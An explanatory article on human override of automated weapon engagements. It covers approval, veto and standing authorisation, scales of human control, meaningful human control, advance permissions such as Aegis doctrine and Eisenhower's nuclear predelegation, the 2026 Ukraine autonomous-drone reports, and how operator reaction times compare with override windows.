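# Human override of automated weapon engagements, and when permission given in advance replaces human control

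## What an engagement decision is, and where a human can stand in it

An engagement is one use of force against one target, from the choice of the target to the effect of the weapon. In an automated engagement, a computer makes some of the decisions, in some weapons including the decision to fire. The best-known weapons of this kind are defensive. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on US warships, shoots at incoming missiles, and Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS protect towns and bases from rockets and shells. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries that own such systems. They explained that countries own them because an attack may arrive with so little warning that people cannot respond adequately.

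Armed forces nonetheless assign people to these weapons. The person's job may be to approve each shot, to watch and stop a wrong one, or only to switch the system on under conditions someone has set beforehand.

### The steps of an engagement

Armed services and textbooks divide an engagement in different ways. This section uses seven steps, shown here in their usual order for a ground-based air-defence battery. The radar detects an object. Software uses its speed, height and path to classify it as an aeroplane, a missile or something else. The battery then identifies whose it is, for instance by checking whether it answers a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. Next, a person or a machine makes the engagement decision, which is the decision to fire at this particular target. The launcher fires an interceptor missile, a radar on the ground or the interceptor's own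 seeker guides it, and it hits or misses.

A person can act at several of these points. Before any object appears, a commander chooses where the battery stands, when it is switched on and what kinds of object it may attack. While the software is still sorting its tracks, an operator who knows that a patrol is on its way home can correct a track's label. At the engagement decision, the operator can approve or refuse the attack. After firing, the operator can often do nothing more unless the weapon can be aborted in flight. People have never been able to call back a thrown rock, as Horowitz and Scharre point out, and only modern weapons let a commander abort or redirect a projectile after launch.

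An override is any human act that reverses or stops the machine's decision. It can only work during the override window, which runs from when a person can first see the decision until the last moment anyone can stop it.

The number of steps a machine performs is a poor guide to how much control a person has. When a fighter pilot fires at an enemy aircraft beyond visual range, sensors and processors supply everything the pilot knows about the target, and a computer steers the missile after launch. The pilot may have only seconds to decide. Horowitz and Scharre still count this as human control, because the pilot judges the particular target at that moment, with some understanding of the weapon and the situation. Human control can also involve several people. In a planned air strike, lawyers, staff officers and commanders may have picked the target days before, and the pilot only carries out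 the strike.

The steps can also come in another order, with firing before detection. *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memorandum by the British non-governmental organisation Article 36, describes sensor-fused munitions such as the SMArt 155 artillery shell. A commander picks an area and the crew fires. The munition's sensors then search the ground for something that matches a stored pattern, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and the weapon strikes the first match. The memorandum includes a warning that a tractor, a lorry or a school bus also has a warm engine. The last human decision concerns an area and a type of object, so no human decides whether to strike the particular vehicle that the weapon destroys.

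### Approval, veto and standing authorisation

The simplest way to tell the possible arrangements apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing.

Under case-by-case approval, the weapon does not fire until a person approves that specific engagement. Military writers call this having a human "in the loop", where the loop is the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. Engineers call it management by consent.

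Under a veto, the machine announces or displays its choice, and the weapon fires unless a person stops it in time. The human is then "on the loop", and engineers call this management by exception.

Standing authorisation is permission given once, in advance, for all engagements that meet stated conditions. The conditions may be narrow (objects on a ballistic path towards this ship, for the next hour) or wide. If they are so wide that they barely limit which targets the weapon will hit, the permission is a blanket pre-authorisation. When a weapon operates under standing authorisation alone, people usually describe the human as "out of the loop". The phrase fits the single engagement, in which no human takes part, but it is a little misleading because people wrote the conditions and switched the weapon on.

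These arrangements are less separate than the loop terms imply. A weapon that fires unless somebody stops it must already have permission to fire, so a veto always depends on a standing authorisation. The veto lets an operator exclude particular engagements from those already permitted. If the operator can no longer veto, the permission remains in force. Under case-by-case approval, by contrast, the weapon does not fire if the operator falls asleep or the data link fails.

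A system-level stop, such as switching the weapon off, is another form of override that is easy to confuse with a veto. It prevents all further engagements but does not affect any that can no longer be stopped. If a ship's crew sees Phalanx hit an aircraft by mistake and shuts the gun down at once, they may well save the next aircraft, but they cannot undo the first hit.

### Scales of control

Engineers were grading the division of work between people and computers long before anyone applied the idea to weapons. Most later writers build on the ten-level scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on the remote control of undersea vehicles. SKYbrary, an online library on aviation safety, carries a version for air traffic control. In that version, the computer gives no help at level 1. It suggests many options at level 2, ranks them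 at level 3 and recommends one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the human approves. At level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. At level 7 it acts and must inform the human, and at level 8 it informs the human only if asked.

Moving from level 5 to level 6 changes the effect of a human's silence from refusing the action to permitting it. Level 6 also sets a "restricted time" for a veto, but the scale does not specify its length, so half a minute and half a second both qualify.

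Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, made a shorter scale for weapons out of this line of research. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, gives five levels:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program offers a list of targets, and a person chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects the target, and a person must approve it before the attack.
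4. A program selects the target, and a person has a restricted time to veto.
5. A program selects the target and starts the attack without human involvement.

Sharkey regards level 1 as ideal and level 2 as possibly acceptable, provided that the operator actually deliberates over the list. Even at level 2, he is wary of ranked lists because a hurried operator will tend to take the top entry. He calls levels 3, 4 and 5 unacceptable. He rejects level 3, which is case-by-case approval, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it. He also objects that the short time to veto at level 4 leaves no room for doubt, and that letting an attack proceed by default undermines legal presumptions that protect civilians.

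Not everyone who campaigns for human control draws the line so high. *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, by Amoroso and Tamburrini, two members of the same committee, rewords Sharkey's two lowest levels. At its level 4, a program selects and engages targets under the supervision of a human "who retains the power to override its choices and abort the attack". At level 5, the program attacks on the basis of goals that people fixed at the planning or activation stage, with no human involvement after that. Both changes are improvements here. The new level 5 includes the earlier human decision, so it plainly describes standing authorisation. The new level 4 describes a power instead of Sharkey's time limit, which raises the question of whether the supervisor really has that power.

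| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | Loop term | Level on the five-level weapons scale | Level on the ten-level general scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case approval | The weapon does not fire | In the loop | 3 | 5 |
| Veto | The weapon fires | On the loop | 4 | 6 |
| Standing authorisation alone | The weapon fires | Out of the loop | 5 | 7 and above |

### Meaningful human control

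Any such scale records who acts and in what order, but not whether the person understood what was happening. The disputed standard of "meaningful human control" was meant to fill that gap. It requires people to have enough knowledge, time and power over a use of force for it to count as theirs.

The term "meaningful human control" entered the debate with Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a criticism of British policy. A minister had told Parliament that the operation of weapon systems would always be under human control. But the Ministry of Defence had written in a 2011 doctrine note that an unmanned aircraft could lawfully fire based on its own sensors, without consulting a human, as long as its controlling system could be shown to assess the legal requirements properly. Article 36 found the two positions hard to reconcile and asked the government to commit to meaningful human control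 over individual attacks. It listed three requirements. Operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, why an object has been suggested as a target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's effects. A human operator must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. Article 36 accepted that a human would always set some parameters of a weapon's mission, but called that alone "clearly not sufficient".

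Article 36 has since said that it coined the phrase, but Amoroso and Tamburrini cite an earlier use, from 2001/2002, in writing on robotic warfare. It is therefore safer to credit Article 36 with making the phrase central to the debate. Others soon adopted it, including Human Rights Watch (2016), which ties it to the "critical functions" of selecting and engaging targets.

The concept of meaningful human control rests on two premises, which the organisation Article 36 (2016) set out in a paper for diplomats discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not exercising control in any substantive sense. Article 36 had already concluded in a November 2013 memorandum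 that having a person "in", "on" or "touching" the loop does not in itself ensure meaningful control. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), mostly US Army researchers, still define the concept by the same two premises.

Horowitz and Scharre, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, wanted a standard that ordinary weapons could meet. They borrowed the button case in a sharper form. Someone sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on, and each press fires a weapon. A human has fired every shot, and yet human control over the weapon is "far from meaningful". From a survey of how forces use weapons today they drew three components:

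- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
- Designers have built and tested the weapon, and the force has trained its operators, so that people can control it effectively.

The two lists are similar, but they differ in what the human has to decide. Article 36 applies human control to each attack, though it accepts that one attack may include several target objects. Horowitz and Scharre ask for a conscious decision about "the use of weapons", which can be a decision to switch on a defensive system for the night. They say people control the systems in those 30 or more countries through the rules of engagement, the decision to activate and live supervision, without having to press a button for each target. Whether that is enough is still disputed.

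### What "supervised" can mean

In the passage just mentioned, supervision means being able to turn the whole system off when the context is no longer appropriate. At Sharkey's level 4, the operator has a limited time to veto an attack. At Amoroso and Tamburrini's level 4, the operator can abort the attack itself. A manufacturer or a ministry could accurately describe all three as "human-supervised", although the operator can save a wrongly chosen target in only some of them.

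The difference matters even within a single proposal. Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow level 4 for weapons that defend places and vehicles with people in them, such as Phalanx, Iron Dome and MANTIS. They rule out level 5 as incompatible with meaningful control. But they concede in a footnote that these defences may need to respond faster than a human can react. When that happens, the operator nominally has level 4 control but no more actual control over that engagement than level 5 would give.

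So the label on a system does not settle who decided to fire. A better test is what the person at the console could still have changed in a particular engagement after the machine chose its target. If they could have changed nothing, the only human decision behind that shot is the permission given at the start, perhaps hours earlier and perhaps by somebody else. It then matters a great deal how narrow that permission was and how much the person who gave it could have known about the target.

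## How permission to fire is given in advance

A standing authorisation usually has several layers. A government or high command sets general rules, a local commander decides how freely to apply them that day, a crew turns the rules and the commander's decision into settings, and somebody switches the weapon on. The weapon then compares whatever its sensors detect with those settings until something ends the permission. People at each layer can widen or narrow the permission, and they may not know exactly what the others have done.

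Armed forces gave permission to fire in advance long before computers could act on it. Old gunnery instructions of the US Pacific Fleet set out when a ship could open fire on aircraft. The range had to justify opening fire, crews could fire automatic guns only at a target in sight, and ships had to show restraint while friendly fighters were attacking the enemy planes effectively. Human gunners applied these conditions and looked at each aircraft before firing, tasks that a sensor and a program perform in an automated weapon.

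### Orders for people

The most general layer is the rules of engagement, which are orders from a government or high command that set out when its military may use force, against whom and with what weapons. They are written for people and often use terms such as "hostile intent" that no radar can measure.

Air-defence commanders add a much shorter instruction, the weapons control order, which they can change within minutes. US and NATO forces use three:

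- Under weapons hold, a unit may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order.
- Under weapons tight, it may fire only at aircraft that it has positively identified as hostile.
- Under weapons free, it may fire at any aircraft that it has not positively identified as friendly.

A unit at weapons tight must not fire on an unidentified aircraft, while a unit at weapons free may shoot it down. Changing the order from tight to free therefore permits the unit to fire on every unidentified aircraft in range.

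A weapons control order does not by itself make a battery automatic. When an operator approves each shot, a weapons free order only widens what the operator may approve. In an automatic mode, however, the battery's settings are the last check before it fires at an unidentified aircraft, so it is important that the crew has matched them to the order in force.

### Settings for machines

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists four families of weapon that can select and engage targets under defined conditions: Phalanx, the Aegis combat system, Patriot, and munitions like the Israeli Harpy, which circles over an area and dives at a radar that starts to transmit. The conditions vary by weapon, as does the share of them that the crew controls.

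Officers on US cruisers and destroyers decide beforehand how Aegis will respond by entering rules that the Navy calls doctrine statements. Each statement pairs conditions, such as a track's range, speed, height, bearing and identity, with a response. The response may be an alert, an engagement that waits for a person's approval, or a launch with no further human action. A ship can therefore require approval for each engagement of an aircraft while giving standing authorisation to fire on low, fast missiles. The crew can deactivate a statement, and a firing-inhibit switch blocks further launches.

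*MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US Navy specification for combat-system manuals, describes the general mechanism without naming Aegis. People use a "doctrine management function" to enter doctrine by hand, selecting and adjusting the system's automated reactions. The specification also requires the manuals to give crews information for developing their own ship's doctrine, emphasizing what the combat system can and cannot do. The permission may therefore differ between two ships with the same equipment.

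The captain also has to decide who may use it. *Battle Orders*, a Navy training slide, lists the choice of equipment modes among the contents of a captain's standing orders. It also raises the question of how much latitude the captain will give the tactical action officer, who fights the ship during a watch, in releasing weapons. Reconstructing the permission behind one automatic launch would require the doctrine statement, the mode, the captain's orders and the rules of engagement.

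Weapons that search for targets on the ground or at sea usually work from a target profile. The artillery shell described earlier, for example, looks for warm engines. A profile may also use movement, shape or speed, according to Outlook India's account of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) position. A commander typically also sets a search area and a time limit.

Every condition in an advance permission to fire must be something a sensor or a clock can check. A commander may want to destroy the enemy's air-defence radars, except any that stand next to a hospital. The weapon can check for a particular radio signal within a set area, so the exception for hospitals depends on where the commander draws that area. If the area contains a hospital, the permission no longer includes the exception, even though the commander still believes it applies.

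The permission can end when its time runs out, when the weapon leaves its area or uses up its ammunition, or when a person cancels it. US and NATO air-defence forces distinguish between two orders to stop. "Cease fire" stops new launches, but missiles already in flight may continue to their targets. "Hold fire" also requires the crew to override engagements already under way by stopping those missiles, if technically possible. Neither order can reach a weapon that flies without a communications link, so only limits that people set before launch can end its permission.

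### What makes a permission narrow or blanket

A joint study for the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute offers a useful way to sort the limits. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, separate controls on the weapon's parameters of use, controls on its environment, and controls through human supervision. Their parameters include the type of target, the task, time and space limits, limits on effects, and provision for deactivation and fail-safes. With a few practical additions, anyone reading a permission can check it against seven points:

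- **Target class.** "Ballistic rockets" excludes nearly everything else in the sky. "Vehicles" excludes very little on a road.
- **Area.** A commander can know what is in a small area, and can more easily keep others out of it.
- **Duration.** The permission may last for one attack, one watch or the rest of the war.
- **Number of engagements.** A cap limits the damage from a mistake that the weapon would otherwise repeat.
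- **Conditions for lapse.** The permission may end if a sensor fails, a friendly patrol sets out or the weapon drifts off course.
- **Renewal.** A renewal that requires the original authoriser to look at the situation again is a new decision. If the permission continues until someone objects, there is no new decision.
- **Loss of the link.** The weapon may stop, return, wait or carry on.

The effect of each limit depends on the others. "Any vehicle" is a wide class, but on a fenced test range with nobody inside, it may settle exactly which vehicles the weapon can hit. This is why Boulanin and colleagues treat control of the environment as a separate measure. Conversely, a careful description of a tank gives little protection if it remains in force for a month over a region where both sides, and perhaps a neutral neighbour, drive the same model.

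The rule for a lost link decides what a supervised drone does when enemy jamming takes away the operator's veto. A rule to hold fire suspends the permission, while a rule to carry on leaves the drone under standing authorisation alone, perhaps for most of the flight. Mathrubhumi's *Nvidia-powered Russian AI drones can select targets without human control* contrasts a remotely piloted drone, which may fail its mission when the link breaks, with an autonomous one that can go on searching and attack. Forces under heavy jamming want autonomous drones for this reason. Crews on the ground face a similar choice, and a US air-defence unit that loses contact with every higher headquarters becomes responsible for its own engagements.

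### The same permission written twice

Imagine a frigate that expects an attack at night. Its captain could write a narrow permission for the automatic mode:

*From 02:00 to 03:00, fire at any object that approaches this ship from the north-east, within 10 kilometres, below 100 metres and faster than 200 metres a second, and that gives no friendly reply to the coded radio query. After four engagements, or if the query equipment fails, return to case-by-case approval. Only the captain may renew this permission.*

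The captain has also ordered friendly aircraft to stay out of the north-east. A broad version might run:

*Until someone cancels this permission, fire at any object within 40 kilometres that gives no friendly reply.*

| What appears | Narrow permission | Broad permission |
|---|---|---|
| A low, fast missile from the north-east at 02:20 | Fires | Fires |
| An airliner at 10,000 metres, with no military equipment to answer the query | Does not fire | Fires |
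| A friendly helicopter from the south with a broken responder | Does not fire | Fires |
| A damaged friendly jet, low and fast from the north-east, with a broken responder | Fires | Fires |
| A fifth missile at 02:45, after four engagements | Waits for approval | Fires |

With the narrow version, the captain has decided almost everything about the targets in advance. The captain does not know which missile will come, but would make the same decision about any of them, and hardly anything else at sea fits the description. The broad version protects only aircraft with working responders, so the ship could destroy a missile, an airliner or its own side's helicopter, depending on what happens to pass by. This makes the broad version a blanket pre-authorisation, despite its range limit and identity check.

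The last two rows show the limits of narrow wording. The damaged jet meets every condition because the captain relied on friendly aircraft obeying the order to stay away, an assumption that isn't in the text. The cap on engagements means the crew must approve a shot at the fifth missile, and they may be too slow.

The area and duration a permission covers also matter, apart from its wording. If aircraft cross the region evenly in all directions, the number that enter a circle in a given time is proportional to its radius. Widening the radius from 10 to 40 kilometres multiplies that number by 4, and leaving the system on for a day instead of an hour multiplies it by 24, so the weapon has to sort 96 times as many aircraft. The lack of limits on height, speed and direction raises the number further.

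One reasonable way to check a permission is to ask whether its author could list the kinds of thing likely to meet its conditions and approve firing on each. The frigate's captain could do this for the first version, though with some worry about stray jets, but nobody could honestly do it for the second.

### How the judgement ages

Even a well-written permission is weaker than case-by-case approval in one respect, because its author judges a class of cases in advance and the weapon later applies that judgement to a single case. Boulanin and colleagues regard this as a core problem, because the surroundings trigger the weapon and the user does not know the specific target, time or place. The judgement does not account for whatever is unusual about the case, and it relies on knowledge that is already minutes or months old.

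How much this matters depends on how quickly the relevant facts change. A fuel depot stays in place, but people near it come and go. Civilians may enter the area before the weapon strikes, as Outlook India notes, or a person's status may change, as when a soldier surrenders. Permission that lasts an hour is short when the targets are missiles over open sea, but very long when they are vehicles in a town.

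Suppose the frigate's permission to fire is safe only while the north-eastern sector is clear, and that each hour there is a one in ten chance that this stops being true without anyone telling the crew. The probability that the assumption still holds is 90 per cent after one hour, about 35 per cent after ten hours and about 8 per cent after a day (0.9 to the powers of 10 and 24). The permission stays the same throughout, and renewing it helps only if the person who renews it checks the sector again.

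The weapon can also change. In *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, published in Homeland Security Newswire, Ayeza Areej distinguishes systems that learn from fixed data before deployment from those that keep learning afterwards. Testers certify a system under particular conditions at a particular time, and Areej argues that this approval means less as an adaptive system keeps updating. An enemy could also deliberately feed it misleading data. Someone who authorizes such a weapon in advance could describe the target class perfectly and still not know what the software would include in it next week.

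However, people who decide in advance can take their time. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) builds on that advantage with a proposal borrowed from medicine, where patients can write down what treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. Devitt's "advance control directive" would be a kind of contract that responsible people draw up before deploying an autonomous system, after working with it at length in training, trials and simulation. Designers would slow down a simulation of a very fast weapon so that people could go through each decision, and speed up a simulation of an underwater vehicle that does almost nothing for weeks. For a swarm, people would study the varied results of many tests before writing guidance.

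A directive written in advance would help with the haste, boredom and poor understanding of the machine that are problems for a supervisor on watch. It would help less with changes that happen after it is written, because it contains only what its writers knew at the time, however long they deliberated. Devitt does not try to specify the operational limits that each directive would need.

### Eisenhower's permission to use nuclear weapons

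Advance permission to fire has also been given to people, not only to machines. In May 1957 President Eisenhower authorised senior US commanders to use nuclear weapons in an emergency without a new decision from him, and in 1959 he approved detailed instructions for applying the authorisation. The arrangement remained secret for decades. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, began publishing declassified documents about it in 1998.

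Eisenhower gave commanders advance permission to fire because he and his advisers feared that a surprise attack would kill the president or cut communications before he could give an order. The instructions covered defence of the United States, defence of US forces abroad against major attack, and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the country. Commanders could use this authority only if time and circumstances clearly did not allow a specific decision by the president or a successor.

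In this case, losing the link brought the permission into force, whereas a cautious engineer would design a drone to lose its permission to fire. This made sense for deterrence, because otherwise an enemy could have prevented retaliation by destroying Washington. But it also meant that commanders would receive the authority when they were likely to know least about what was going on.

The permission also became outdated. According to notes of a White House meeting in October 1968, the instructions then in force under President Johnson called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or out of reach during an attack, even if the attack was conventional or accidental. By then the two countries were open rivals. Johnson's advisers thought the instructions dangerous and recommended new ones that allowed a limited response or a response against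 one country alone, and ruled out a nuclear response to a conventional attack.

Eisenhower left the later decision to his commanders, who still had to judge at the time whether an attack was real and whether anyone could reach the president. An automatic mode has no person making that judgment, so no one in it can respond to what its author failed to foresee.

### The drones reported in June and July 2026

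Two reports from the war in Ukraine describe standing authorisation for weapons with no link to an operator. The evidence for the two reports is very different, although they are often mentioned together.

The first report appeared in *New Scientist* on 10 June 2026 and concerns a test about two years earlier. Some later summaries, including Areej's, omit the test's date, which makes it look as if it happened that summer. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), Ukrainian forces tried out ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar around the middle of 2024. HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* ("Terminators at the front") reports that the quadcopters flew 3 to 5 kilometres towards the front in about ten minutes, then switched to a "Terminator mode" in which an AI model searched for targets and attacked them.

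The source is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker who supplied the technology. His description of the permission leaves little room for limits on the type of target: "Everything it sees will be killed." The drones had no video link. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that people sent piloted drones to the area afterwards and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

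Kokhanovskyy's account of the attacks may well be true, but he is its only source, he has a product to sell, and he inferred the deaths from what others found. HuffPost Greece adds that he did not oversee the test himself and that no recording of the attacks exists. Kyiv has not confirmed the account, and Ukrainian rules prohibit AI control of the final stage of an attack on people. Tom's Hardware seems too generous in calling this the most compelling evidence yet that an AI alone has decided to kill people.

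Physical evidence supports the second report. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. *The New York Times* investigated, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) explains why Ukrainian experts and officials concluded that the drone chose its own target. It flew in a group of about six that sent no radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. They carried small Nvidia computers without encryption, so investigators could examine the stored terrain images and code that, by their account, showed what kinds of object the drone could recognise and attack. The experts believe that operators programmed a flight to the station and that the software then picked the final target, probably propane tanks.

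The missing antenna shows that nobody could steer or stop the drone in flight. But a drone without a link can also fly to a point that its operator fixed before launch, so the code is better evidence that software selected the target. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that Nvidia confirmed that modules in the newspaper's photographs were its Jetson Orin model. This establishes what the computers were but not what they did on 6 July. Meduza points out that the newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The reporters saw and photographed two other drones. Outlook India found no public Russian confirmation. The claim that Russia has sent out drones of this type is therefore well supported, although by one side in the war, while the claim about this particular drone depends more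 heavily on Ukrainian investigators.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, told the newspaper that the strike may be the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. There were earlier signs of such weapons. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* cites Ukrainian analysis of another Russian drone, the V2U, that also lacked the parts an operator would need to control it. Three days before the strike, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (Levytska, 2026) reported a claim by Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, that Russia was already using large numbers of autonomous Molniyas there. By the autumn he was speaking of dozens a day in that sector, according to UA.News' *Russia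 is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*. Nobody has published an independent check of those numbers.

The permissions in the two reports differ as much as the evidence does. If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, his drones had limited area and endurance but practically no limit on the class of target, so their users had decided little beyond where the drones could attack. The Molniya's operators apparently chose one petrol station and a few kinds of object inside it. That permission is fairly narrow by the seven points above, but its narrowness doesn't make attacking a petrol station in a city a good choice.

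Tom's Hardware reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, so the permission did not determine who died either. A pilot with a working link might have pulled up or crashed in the same way. Zaporizhzhia's defenders have since put up plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. If the sheeting works, the tanks will no longer match the drones' stored profile of them, and without a link nobody can correct that profile once a drone is in the air.

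## Whether there is time to override

Nobody can override a drone without an antenna once it is in the air. Most automated weapons leave a person some time to override them, at least in theory. Anyone who knows the speeds and distances can estimate how much time there is for a particular weapon and threat, and compare it with the time a person needs to intervene.

The time available is the override window, *W*. The time a person needs, *T*, is a sum of five parts:

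*T* = notice + understand + decide + act + wait for the system to obey

To override an engagement, the operator must notice that the machine has chosen a target, work out what the target is, decide whether to intervene and operate a control. The command must then reach the weapon, which must stop firing, turn away or destroy itself. An override is possible only if the time these steps take, *T*, is shorter than the time available, *W*.

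Response times vary between people and between occasions, so comparing averages can mislead. A better measure is *p*, the probability that *T* is shorter than *W*. If *p* is 0.9, one attempted override in ten comes too late. Operators may also fail to intervene when they have plenty of time, but that is a separate problem.

### A missile seen at 25 kilometres

In this example, with illustrative figures, a ship's radar first detects a missile 25 kilometres away, flying straight at the ship. The software takes 10 seconds to classify it and display a decision to fire. To be useful, the ship's interceptor must launch at least 15 seconds before the missile would arrive.

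| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from detection to arrival | 83 s | 28 s |
| Machine classification | 10 s | 10 s |
| Last useful launch, before arrival | 15 s | 15 s |
| Time left for a person | 58 s | 3 s |

The faster missile is three times as fast, but it leaves the officer only about a twentieth as much time, because the two fixed delays stay the same. The ship would have to detect it at 75 kilometres to give the officer 58 seconds.

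Under case-by-case approval, the officer must say yes within those 58 or 3 seconds, or the ship does not fire. Under a veto, the officer has the same time only if the software delays launch until the last useful moment. If it launches as soon as it has classified the missile, the officer has no time to veto at either speed, unless the crew can abort the interceptor in flight. The length of the veto window therefore depends partly on a setting that somebody chose, though delaying launch also has disadvantages.

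Now suppose that eight missiles appear together and the officer needs 10 seconds to check each. The officer can finish five checks in time if the missiles are slow, but none if they are fast. In the slow case, case-by-case approval leaves three missiles with no interceptor launched against them. Under a veto, the ship fires at all eight, including three that the officer has not checked. A second officer would allow all eight slow missiles to be checked, since each officer could check up to five. Extra officers would not help against the fast missiles, because each would still need 10 seconds and have only 3.

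The fixed 10 seconds hides the variation. Assume instead that half of all checks take less than 10 seconds and that one in twenty takes more than about 23 (a log-normal distribution, in which a few responses are very slow). The chance of finishing one check in time is then:

| Window | *p* |
|---|---|
| 3 s | 1% |
| 10 s | 50% |
| 15 s | 79% |
| 20 s | 92% |
| 58 s | over 99.9% |

The average check under this assumption takes 11.3 seconds, but an officer who has exactly that long has only about a 60 per cent chance of finishing. If the checks are independent, the chance of completing five in 58 seconds is also about 60 per cent.

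### How fast people react

People react fastest when they have nothing to work out. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, asked 1,469 adults to click a mouse whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. The participants took 0.231 seconds on average, or 0.213 seconds after correction for equipment delays.

Even a simple choice makes people much slower to react. In Der and Deary (2017), *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age*, 2,196 people in the west of Scotland first pressed a single button when a zero appeared, and then pressed whichever of four buttons matched a digit. Although the screen showed the right answer, choosing among four buttons roughly doubled the average reaction time, from 0.29 to 0.54 seconds at age 30 and from 0.35 to 0.73 seconds at age 69.

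Stopping an action also takes time. Michel, Garnier-Allain and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control*, had students press a key to show which way an arrow pointed. In a quarter of the trials the arrow turned red after a short delay, and the students had to hold back the key press. Researchers cannot see the moment a person cancels a movement, so they infer it from a model in which a "go" process races against a "stop" process. By this estimate, the students needed about 0.23 seconds to stop. An officer already reaching for the approval button when a friendly reply appears on the screen must also cancel a movement in time, but without the practice the students had a few minutes earlier.

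Experiments on automated cars come closer to a supervisor's job, because a person who has been watching, or doing something else, suddenly has to act. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in driving simulators. Take-over time was measured from the warning or critical event to the driver's first intervention by brake, steering wheel or button. The 520 mean take-over times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

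Circumstances explain some of that range. The average was 2.25 seconds when urgency was high and 3.95 when it was low. It was 3.61 seconds for drivers who were holding a device and 2.54 for those who weren't. Drivers were also about a second faster the second time they took over than the first, which is a concern if an operator is expected to handle a rare event after months of quiet. The longest mean came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it probably reflects how long they chose to take as well as how long they needed.

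These are group averages, and Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that individual drivers could have been much slower. The spread also grew with the average (the correlation was 0.82), so conditions that slow people down also tend to make their timing less predictable. For a weapon, a hard case therefore lowers *p* through both the longer average time and the wider spread.

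In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a newer review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) also warn that a system designed around the mean take-over time will give some drivers too little time. They suggest predicting the take-over time for each driver and situation, then adding a buffer. They say more time is not always better, because drivers may treat a very early warning as a false alarm. They also calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 take-overs that four vehicle manufacturers had reported, less than half the average that Zhang and colleagues found. Simulator results therefore do not apply directly to real cars, let alone to air defence.

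The danger also continues after the first movement on the controls. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, examined 2,031 real-road take-overs in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when its driver-assistance system switched off. In 78.5 per cent of cases, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, time to collision reached its lowest point an average of about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

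This shows a delay between regaining control and changing the outcome. It does not show that the drivers made things worse, since people tend to take over when a gap is already closing. In the sum for *T*, the delay belongs to the last part, and it can be longer than the simple reaction that started the override.

### Pressing a button and judging a target

A driver who takes over in a hurry can often brake before finding out what is wrong. An air-defence officer has no such safe default, because a mistaken veto may let a missile hit the ship and a mistaken approval may destroy an airliner. The officer therefore has to understand the target before acting, a step that reaction-time experiments leave out. Understanding the target may mean comparing its height and course with known air traffic, looking for a reply to the coded radio query, or calling another ship.

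Israel's remotely operated machine guns along the Gaza fence give a rough idea of the difference. Israeli sources have said that authorising a lethal shot is complex but can take under two minutes. Two full minutes would be more than 200 times as long as a 30-year-old took to choose among four buttons in Der and Deary's study, and longer than the slow missile's whole flight in the example.

Devitt quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro's requirement that people who verify targets and initiate lethal force "be allowed sufficient time" to deliberate. Neither that requirement nor most definitions of meaningful human control specify how much time is sufficient. Devitt accepts that training can speed up rule-of-thumb responses, up to a point, but argues that people cannot speed up conscious, reflective reasoning in the same way.

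In 3 seconds, a well-trained officer might manage to apply a rule such as "stop the attack if the target answers the query". This could save an aircraft, so the option to override is worth having. But whoever wrote the rule made the judgement earlier, and software could apply the rule faster than the officer.

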